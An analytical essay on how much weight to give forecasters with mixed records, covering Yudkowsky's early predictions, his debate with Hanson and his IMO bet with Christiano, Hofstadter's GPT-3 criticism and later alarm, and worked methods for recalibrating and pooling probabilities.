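In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team would combine some new insights with published ones and write a program clever enough to improve itself, and its abilities would then explode. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge.

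Garfinkel mainly objected that such an extreme prediction needed much stronger reasons than Yudkowsky gave. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. Another was that a small improvement in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that a mind might need only a short program and still be impossible to build without enormous computing power.

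Garfinkel also thought that events had favoured Hanson. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, disagreed in a reply that Garfinkel called useful. Gwern was amazed that anyone could see the rise of neural networks as a victory for Hanson, who had expected many small, specialised programs. Instead, simple designs that fit into a few dozen lines of code had taken over one field after another, which Gwern considered close to what Yudkowsky had described.

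They can both be right, because the debate covered several questions:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power will advanced AI need? | Little | A great deal | A great deal |
| Will one general design do most tasks? | Yes | No, many specialised modules | Largely yes |
| Will a small, obscure team get there first? | Yes | No | Large companies lead |
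| Will there be one sudden jump? | Yes | No | Not so far |

Christiano, who took part in the discussion, also gave a mixed verdict. When another commenter cited him as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad, he replied that only Hanson's dates for AI looked bad, and that the world had turned out more like Hanson's predictions of gradual progress spread over many developers. The MIRI employee agreed that Yudkowsky had underestimated both neural networks and the computing power AI would need, but still thought Hanson had done worse.

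In his reflections, Garfinkel narrowed his criticism, saying only that it had been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a sudden jump, because nobody had yet answered several good arguments against one. That criticism does not depend on how the debate turns out.

He also said he might drop the example about theorems. The theorems show that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if pursuing a single measurable goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had argued that this result alone does not make advanced AI dangerous. In a comment on the essay, Shah said Yudkowsky might have meant a better argument, which is that people will build AIs to achieve things, so they will tend to build ones with goals. Anyone judging Yudkowsky's record needs to settle which argument he was making before counting it as a mistake.

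### Youth and correction

The angriest objection came from a commenter Garfinkel calls Oli, who compared using the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old high-school essay. He listed some of his own teenage beliefs, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. The comparison was a little unfair, since Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last revised his essay. Oli conceded this after another commenter pointed it out, explaining that he had still been at school in Germany at nineteen.

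Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject at length, reached an unusual conclusion and helped to found an organisation because of it, rather than just repeating something he had heard. The MIRI employee thought that acting on the belief reflected well on Yudkowsky, since it is better to act on an alarming belief than to hold it and do nothing. That may be true as a judgment of character, but acting on a belief is also evidence of confidence in it, as Levy's £500 stake was, so it makes the miss more informative about overconfidence.

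The tests of relevance can be applied to the three main examples by setting them beside the claim that worried Garfinkel in 2022:

| | The 2022 claim | Nanotechnology | His team's AI | The 2008 debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Nanotechnology | AI | AI |
| Time horizon | Soon, but no fixed date | About ten years | About ten years | No fixed date |
| Kind of question | What AI will do to people | When a technology will arrive and how people will use it | When a plan will succeed | How AI will develop |
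| Direction of error | Too alarming, if wrong | Too soon | Too soon | Too little computing power |
| Yudkowsky's age | Early forties | About 20 | 21 | Late twenties |
| His later view | – | Disowned | Disowned | Mostly defended |

Yudkowsky used much the same method throughout. He reasoned from general principles about machines that nobody had built, and he trusted his conclusions even when most experts disagreed. This similarity is the best argument for taking the old misses seriously, although there may be little besides general principles to reason from on such questions.

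On the other tests, the clearer misses are less relevant. Garfinkel noted that this tends to happen because predictions about a transformative technology take time to resolve, so the unambiguous cases will usually be old.

Yudkowsky has publicly disowned what he wrote before 2003. The MIRI employee pointed to a 20,000-word (approximately) series of essays in which Yudkowsky examines his early mistakes under titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel thought the essays mainly explain why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI, not why his dates were wrong. But Oli found a passage in which Yudkowsky mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" for expecting superhuman AI in 2020 and a nanotechnological war before 2015. So Yudkowsky has admitted that his dates were wrong, and Oli read the passage as blaming the errors on ignorance of cognitive biases and probability.

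One commenter insisted that disowning a prediction does not erase it from the record, and Oli replied that people should still trust a forecaster more if he has visibly learned from a miss. Both can be right, because the miss stays in the record but a forecaster who has found its cause is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel wanted to see what Yudkowsky had learned from the nanotechnology scare and how he had applied the lesson to AI. This was reasonable, because someone can regret the particular dates he predicted and still be too confident in the next alarming conclusion.

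### Originality and calibration

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wrote the most substantial reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people give his views too much weight. But he called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". He was responding to an earlier version of that conclusion, which set a lower bar than the current one by comparing Yudkowsky with anyone who "seems smart" and has spent "a reasonable amount of time" on the subject.

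Ngo argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since people with no embarrassing misses have mostly never made a big claim. He also said that hindsight makes it hard to see how many foolish things the rest of us would have said in Yudkowsky's position. On this view, deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and his exact probabilities matter much less.

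Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities may not deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the people he was writing for already took AI risk seriously, but they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

Suppose an inventor has ten new ideas, is 90% sure of each, and is right about three. Her Brier score is 0.57, worse than the 0.21 of a cautious colleague who has no ideas of his own but gives each of hers a 30% chance. You need his estimates to decide how much money to put into each idea, but you wouldn't have the three good ones without the inventor.

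Ngo's argument therefore excuses the seven failures but not the 90%. An original thinker can say that an idea is important but probably wrong. Ngo offered one explanation for the high numbers, which is that some people state what their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust for what everyone else thinks. If readers trust only the second group, they will be deferring to people who are deferring to others. Forecasters could reduce that danger by giving their estimates both before and after adjusting for others' views.

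Gwern argued instead from Yudkowsky's originality, saying that the movement towards his views should count heavily in his favour. In the 1990s almost nobody took the risk seriously, and by 2022 institutes were studying it, largely because of Yudkowsky. Garfinkel answered with an imagined forecaster who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and other people raise their estimates, say from 1% to 5%. The forecaster noticed a danger early, but 50% may still have been much too high.

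Garfinkel granted that the first person to take a theory seriously often knows it best, but that person may also be attached to it or have believed it before the evidence justified doing so. Yudkowsky also wasn't always first. One commenter found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Bostrom explained to him that a highly intelligent AI need not be motivated to act morally, an idea Yudkowsky later made central to his own case.

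Garfinkel conceded in his reflections that he had not shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's failed predictions against his long study of the subject. He said he should have either defended the conclusion about deference more fully or presented the essay as "some evidence" about Yudkowsky's reliability. The examples support that weaker claim.

### Deferring to a worldview

Ngo also thought Garfinkel was correcting for overconfidence in the wrong way. Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky no more weight than other researchers. Ngo preferred to reduce Yudkowsky's confidence first, then give considerable weight to the corrected worldview as a connected set of beliefs, rather than weighing each probability separately. He argued that coherent worldviews are rare, and that someone who picks probabilities from different people can end up with a plan that makes sense to none of them.

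Shah replied that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions. One of his examples was an imagined organisation for solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. How large should its budget be? Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, and supposed that Yudkowsky would put this at 90% and everyone else at 10%. If you ignore Yudkowsky, the value is 0.1. If you halve his confidence and give him 30% of the weight, it is:

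0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The difference is about twofold, which Ngo considered small beside the other uncertainties in such decisions.

Shah called this a crazy way to judge whether something is worth paying for. If one person is 70% sure that a deworming charity works and another is 50% sure, their estimates of its value may differ by much more than a factor of 1.4, because they may also disagree about how much good it would do. He thought he and Yudkowsky often differed by several *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the risk is 50%, it does so in half of cases, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable.

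Shah got the 99.99% figure second-hand. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure, after allowing for his own possible mistakes, was about 95%. If so, the gap in the pandemic example would shrink to tenfold.

Ngo and Shah were partly comparing different things, since Ngo averaged two views and Shah compared the views themselves. With 30% of the weight on a survival chance of 0.01% and 70% on one of 50%, the average is 35%. Pandemic work then loses less than a third of the value it would have at 50%, which supports Ngo. But suppose Yudkowsky's view makes a project worth 1,000 units and everyone else's makes it worth 1. The average is about 300, or about 150 if Yudkowsky's figure is first halved for overconfidence. So an extreme view changes the average much more when it implies that something is enormously valuable than when it implies that something is nearly worthless. Ngo found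 only a twofold difference because he assumed that the two sides disagreed only about a probability.

Ngo then explained that he would work out what to do under each worldview and look for a compromise that preserves the top priorities of each, instead of averaging values. Shah accepted this as a reasonable method but pointed out that the weights still matter. Someone who lowers a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of their total resources away from the projects that worldview supports.

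Old misses should therefore still affect how much weight a forecaster's views get. Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their past advice would have worked. Shah agreed that this would be the best guide, rating it 7 out of 10 for relevance, but only 1 out of 10 for ease of assessment. He gave people's stated beliefs 3 for relevance and 5 for ease of assessment. They agreed that it matters more whether someone's beliefs pointed in the right direction than whether the probabilities were exact.

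### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would settle soon, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal there under the time limits of an existing challenge for AI systems. They staked their reputations, not money.

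These terms still left some gaps. Yudkowsky had said the ability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 contest. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano argued for his own, more precise version. A trader there reported that Christiano would concede whether the AI wrote its proofs in formal code or in ordinary language.

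No AI had reached gold when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* previewed the July 2025 contest. A few days after the contest, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

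He did better on a related forecast. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six, and Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's model could not solve problem six.

After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" chance of an AI winning gold as exactly 16%. Christiano had given 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano called this one *bit* of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should raise Yudkowsky's chance from 50% to at most 67%. It would take five such wins in a row to pass 95%.

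The ratio is modest because both men expected the event not to happen. Their squared errors are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One commenter had said 30%, and another thought most people working on neural networks would give more than 16%. Yudkowsky did not foresee the result, though he did better than Christiano and much better than the superforecasters who gave 2.3% on a similar question.

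Even a ratio of 2 may be too high. A commenter suggested something nearer 1.05, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that a very small update would be reasonable. He described his forecast as a hunch about a field he had never worked in, and said he had almost no trend to extrapolate from.

He expected a gold medal to change his views about AI more than his view of Yudkowsky. He had planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But the olympiad tested predictions about how fast AI would improve, so it provides little evidence about Yudkowsky's most alarming claim, that AI would kill people.

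His early dates had been much too soon, but this forecast was too cautious. Someone who remembered the nanotechnology miss and halved his 16% would have arrived at Christiano's 8% and done worse. One forecast can't show that the old fault has gone, but it is a reason not to assume that he always expects too much.

More tests of this kind would help, but the two men had trouble finding any. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had named several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was close to ending, when the winnings would be little use to him.

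## Setting the weight on the next forecast

To act on someone's forecast, you need a probability of your own. You can get one by correcting the forecaster's stated probability for their known faults and then combining the result with what else you know.

### Correcting the stated probability

*Recalibration* means correcting a forecaster's stated probability for their known overconfidence or one-sided error. The usual formula uses the *logit* of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

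logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

Here p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. In terms of odds, you raise the stated odds to the power a and then multiply by e^b. An a below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling forecasts towards 50%, and b corrects one-sided error by moving them all the same way. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a stated 95% has odds of 19 to 1, the square root of 19 is about 4.4, and odds of 4.4 to 1 are a probability of about 81%. These illustrative corrections show the difference:

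| Stated probability | Overconfidence halved on the logit scale (a = 0.5, b = 0) | Odds doubled (a = 1, b = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 81% | 97% |

If a forecaster has given many probabilities, you can estimate a and b from the outcomes. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) uses a form of logistic regression to find the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. Most public figures have given too few probabilities for this, so you have to start from what is typical of similar people. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% sure, which implies an a of about 0.39.

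The result of the one-sided correction depends on how you word the question. Suppose someone underrates machines, so you double their odds that a machine will pass some test. A stated 20% chance of passing becomes 33%. But if you instead double the odds of the equivalent 80% chance of failing, you get 89%, which leaves only 11% for passing. Guthrie and Franck therefore correct the probability that the event will happen and subtract the result from 1 to get the probability that it won't.

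Pulling forecasts towards 50% is also a mistake when the events are rare. If only 10% of claims of some kind come true, setting b to (1 − a) · logit(10%) pulls forecasts towards 10%. With a = 0.5, a stated 95% then falls to 59% instead of 81%.

Recalibration can't add knowledge the forecaster lacks. If someone's 90% claims come true no more often than their 60% claims, the best value of a is 0, and you learn nothing from the forecasts beyond how often such events happen.

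### Combining it with your own view

The simplest way to combine two probabilities is a weighted average, which statisticians call a *linear pool*. If w is the weight on the forecaster and q is your own estimate:

linear pool = w · p′ + (1 − w) · q

Suppose you give a weight of 0.25 to the corrected 81% and 0.75 to your own 30%. The result is about 43%. A *logarithmic pool* averages the logits instead:

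logit(pool) = w · logit(p′) + (1 − w) · logit(q)

With the same figures this also gives about 43%, so the choice of rule often doesn't matter, but it does when someone is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two experts who put an event at 0.1% and 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. The lower figure is better if the 0.1% comes from strong evidence, but 25% is safer if it comes from a habit of exaggerating.

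Logarithmic pooling therefore assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, and it fails badly if they aren't. If an invented forecaster says 99.99% and you say 30%, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the logarithmic pool is 84%. Recalibrating their forecast first with a = 0.5 lowers the pool to 63%. The linear pool is about 47% with or without recalibration.

Linear pooling fails in the opposite direction, by wasting some of what the experts know. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but each expert gives that a probability of only about 50%, so their average is also about 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 95%.

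*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each rule also has a formal inconsistency. With linear pooling, the answer depends on whether you pool before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two people give a claim 20% and 80%, and then evidence arrives that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If you pool first, you go from 50% to 80%. If each person updates first, they reach 50% and 94%, and the average is 72%. Logarithmic pooling gives 80% in either order, but its answer depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. In one of the thesis's examples, one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The logarithmic pool gives sun 75%, or 68% if you merge cloud and rain into "no sun" before pooling.

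For a forecaster whose calibration you doubt, the linear pool is usually the safer choice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Neither rule accounts for whether forecasters based their opinions on the same evidence. In another example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, two people forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Each has seen one flip come up heads, so each says 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because two heads are stronger evidence than one. Moving a pooled forecast further from the starting estimate, which is 1/2 here, is called *extremizing*, and it improves forecasts when people have separate information.

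With famous forecasters, the danger is usually giving them too much weight. If ten friends have all read the same author and you give each of them the same weight as yourself, that author gets ten elevenths of the total. The friends should count as one opinion unless some of them have evidence of their own. Your own estimate may also include the author's view. You can avoid counting it twice by starting from the estimate you would have made without knowing what the author thinks.

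You can also easily penalise a forecaster twice for the same misses. Recalibration corrects for how much the forecaster exaggerates, while the weight should reflect how much they know that you don't. If you know nothing about a question and hear from one calibrated expert, you should adopt the expert's forecast, a condition that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) treats as fundamental. So if you have already shrunk someone's 95% to 81% because of past overconfidence, you shouldn't also lower their weight for that overconfidence.

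### Why a miss does not support the opposite view

A poor record should usually move a forecaster's influence towards zero. Treating their forecasts as evidence for the opposite goes further and requires a negative value of a. The formula allows this, but it is right only if events are less likely when the forecaster predicts them.

Forecasters who are wrong more often than right are much rarer than forecasters with bad scores. Someone who always says 90% and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. But anyone who bet against their claims would still lose most of the bets. Tetlock's hedgehogs also did worse than random guessing, though overconfidence alone can produce that result.

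Even a hit rate below 50% can be evidence in a forecaster's favour. Suppose a futurist predicts changes that well-informed people would give a 20% chance, and 42% of those changes happen. Each prediction is still more likely to fail than to come true, but it is a reason to think the change more likely than you otherwise would.

When a claim fails, more than one alternative also usually remains possible. Simon's 1967 deadline for a computer chess champion passed without one, but that didn't show that Dreyfus was right about chess, and a computer champion did arrive thirty years late.

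Reversing a forecast makes sense when the forecaster is wrong more often than chance, in a known direction and for a reason that still applies. Suppose a colleague reads the office barometer backwards. It rains on half of all days, but on only a third of the days when she says there is an 80% chance of rain. You can then set a to −0.5 until she learns to read the barometer correctly. If you don't know the cause, you need a long record. It takes about 194 forecasts to tell a 40% hit rate from a 50% one, by the same standard used earlier to tell 80% from 70%.

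### When you have checked the argument yourself

If you can follow a forecaster's argument, you can judge it directly, and the record matters less. How much less depends on how good you are at finding mistakes. Suppose that 80% of the arguments from a forecaster with a good record are sound, compared with 40% from one with a poor record. You examine an argument and find nothing wrong. If you never reject a sound argument, the illustrative probabilities that this one is sound are:

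| Share of flawed arguments you would catch | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 89% | 57% |
| 90% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 98.5% |

A mathematician checking a short proof may be near the bottom row, where the author's track record hardly matters. Few people can honestly place themselves there on questions about the future of technology. Shannon's case against brute-force chess would have passed almost any check in 1950. Forecasters also choose which evidence to show you, and you can't learn what they left out by examining what they show.

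Once a forecaster's argument has changed your own estimate, their probability should get less weight. That probability rests partly on the same argument, so combining it with your estimate at full weight would count the argument twice.

### Hofstadter's criticism of GPT-3

In June 2022 Hofstadter published an essay in The Economist about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) reprints it. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, and it gave serious answers, including that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016 and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind GPT-3's fluent prose, only a vast amount of absorbed text.

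He also thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that. He wrote that his record for predicting the future "isn't particularly impressive".

Readers didn't need Hofstadter's forecasting record to judge the GPT-3 answers in his essay, because they could question GPT-3 themselves. Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, repeated some of the questions and got similar nonsense. When he told GPT-3 beforehand to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did. He concluded that the essay may have revealed more about how Hofstadter asked his questions than about language models.

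Other people tried the same thing in the discussion *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, with mixed results. In one test GPT-3 rejected the absurd questions but also a sensible one about the size of a writer's childhood home. One commenter objected that the hint makes the task far easier. GPT-3 might start with a 1 in 10,000 probability that a question is nonsense without the hint, and 1 in 3 with it. On those guesses, reaching 80% would take evidence favoring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 without the hint, but only 8 to 1 with it. This is a good objection, so Sejnowski's test weakened Hofstadter's conclusion but didn't refute it.

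Hofstadter's forecasting record matters more for his claim that GPT-3's silly answers showed it lacked concepts, because that claim was harder to check than the answers themselves. He had also chosen nine exchanges from what he called "all sorts of" probes, so readers couldn't see how often GPT-3 had done well.

The essay implied that a network trained only on text would not learn to recognise absurd questions, though Hofstadter allowed that one with senses and a body might eventually do so. In his failed 1979 chess forecast, he had underrated machines because he thought they could do a demanding task only by working somewhat as a mind does, and his 2022 GPT-3 forecast rested on a similar belief. The chess miss was old, but it passes the tests of subject and direction. In the earlier illustration, the odds of a music forecast that depended fully on the failed premise fell by about two thirds.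 The GPT-3 forecast had some new evidence behind it, so halving its odds seems reasonable.

Suppose, then, that Hofstadter was 90% sure and you were at 50%. Give him a weight of 0.25 in a linear pool, and use an a of 0.4, close to the figure for Tetlock's experts. His 90% becomes 71% without the chess miss and 55% with it. All the figures in this table are illustrative, and each row below the top one changes a single assumption:

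| Assumption | Your final estimate without the miss | With the miss | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 55% | 51% | −4 |
| Weight of 0.75 on Hofstadter | 65% | 53% | −12 |
| Miss cuts his odds to a quarter | 55% | 47% | −8 |
| He had already allowed for the miss | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| He was 70% sure | 52% | 48% | −4 |
| Your own estimate was 20% | 33% | 29% | −4 |
| Logarithmic pool | 55% | 51% | −4 |

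The effect of the miss depends mostly on how much weight you gave him beforehand and how relevant you think the miss is. His exact confidence and the pooling rule barely affect it. Your own estimate doesn't change the effect of the miss, but it changes the final answer more than anything else in the table.

The row in which he had already allowed for the miss deserves some credence, because he had admitted the chess error long before and his remark about his record suggests that he was trying to be careful. But that remark was about when machines might become conscious, and he gave no such warning about his claim that GPT-3 had no concepts.

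### What happened to the criticism

The forecast about text-only networks failed quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and commenters in the same discussion reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without any hint.

The weakness he had found lasted longer. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that language models from every company accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when some of Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Peter Gostev produced these figures by testing over 80 models. He explains on Arena that three AI models grade each answer and agree about 80% of the time.

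Language models still have trouble with questions that contain a subtler false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling which questions had one. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on personal devices invented answers to 69% of 110 such questions, but comparable models did so far less often. So Hofstadter had described a real and persistent fault, but he was wrong to treat it as proof of how little such networks could ever understand.

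In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a harsher conclusion about the theory behind Hofstadter's views. He read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young and took from it that intelligence depends on self-reference, a system's ability to represent itself. AI models now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and nobody had to build self-reference into them. A defender can reply that Hofstadter never wrote that engineers would have to build it in, and that it emerged during training. Aaronson accepts the first point, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find emergent self-reference a useful way to think about language models. He leaves open whether consciousness has something to do with self-reference.

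### Hofstadter's alarm about being surpassed

A year after the essay, in a podcast interview published in June 2023, Hofstadter said that machines might very soon be far more intelligent than people. He had once expected them to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. Now he wavered between five years and twenty, and said he could not know. He said the prospect terrified him and depressed him every day.

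Hofstadter's fear wasn't entirely new. He had told a group of Google researchers in 2014 that he was terrified. He also kept some of his doubts. In an essay quoted in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he called models such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were filling the world with fakery. That complaint would stand even if machines never surpassed anyone. In a later letter, reprinted in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Hofstadter dismissed language models' talk about their own consciousness as glib and empty. This is compatible with his fear, because a machine could surpass people at most tasks without being conscious.

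His failed chess prediction is little help in judging his later alarm about machines. He erred on chess by expecting too little of machines, and by the time of the alarm he expected a great deal, so the earlier error doesn't show that he is probably wrong again. It would also be a mistake to correct for that error by concluding that machines will surpass people even sooner than he says. That correction is based on a view he had given up, and people who abandon a strong view sometimes go too far the other way.

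Suppose you read his remarks as a 60% chance that machines will surpass people within twenty years, and your own estimate is 40%. With the same weight and the same a as before, the pooled forecast is 44%. If you wrongly double his odds because he used to underrate machines, it is 48%, and if you ignore him, it stays at 40%. With these invented figures, how you treat his record changes the forecast by at most eight points.

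So the alarm needs separate support. The change of mind may itself provide some, because a long-standing skeptic's conversion can be better evidence than an enthusiast's continued enthusiasm. Suppose such a skeptic has a 30% chance of converting if machines really are about to surpass people and a 10% chance if they are not. One conversion triples the odds that they are. But the skeptics who didn't convert count too. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, knew about his fears, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) she still argues that AI doesn't think or reason as people do. If you count her as unconverted, her case multiplies the odds by 70/90, and the two cases together multiply them by about 2.3.

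Even that is too much if you have already seen what convinced Hofstadter. He pointed mainly to the public performance of systems such as GPT-4, which anyone could try. He also said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he called himself naive. His surprise is good evidence that his old theory was wrong, but weaker evidence about what machines will do next, because a person whose theory has just failed may have nothing reliable to replace it.

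Aaronson's description of current models suggests that events since 2023 have mostly gone the way Hofstadter feared. But Hofstadter described AI eclipsing humans in general, which is more than outperforming most people at well-defined tasks, and the shorter of his two guesses about timing runs until 2028.
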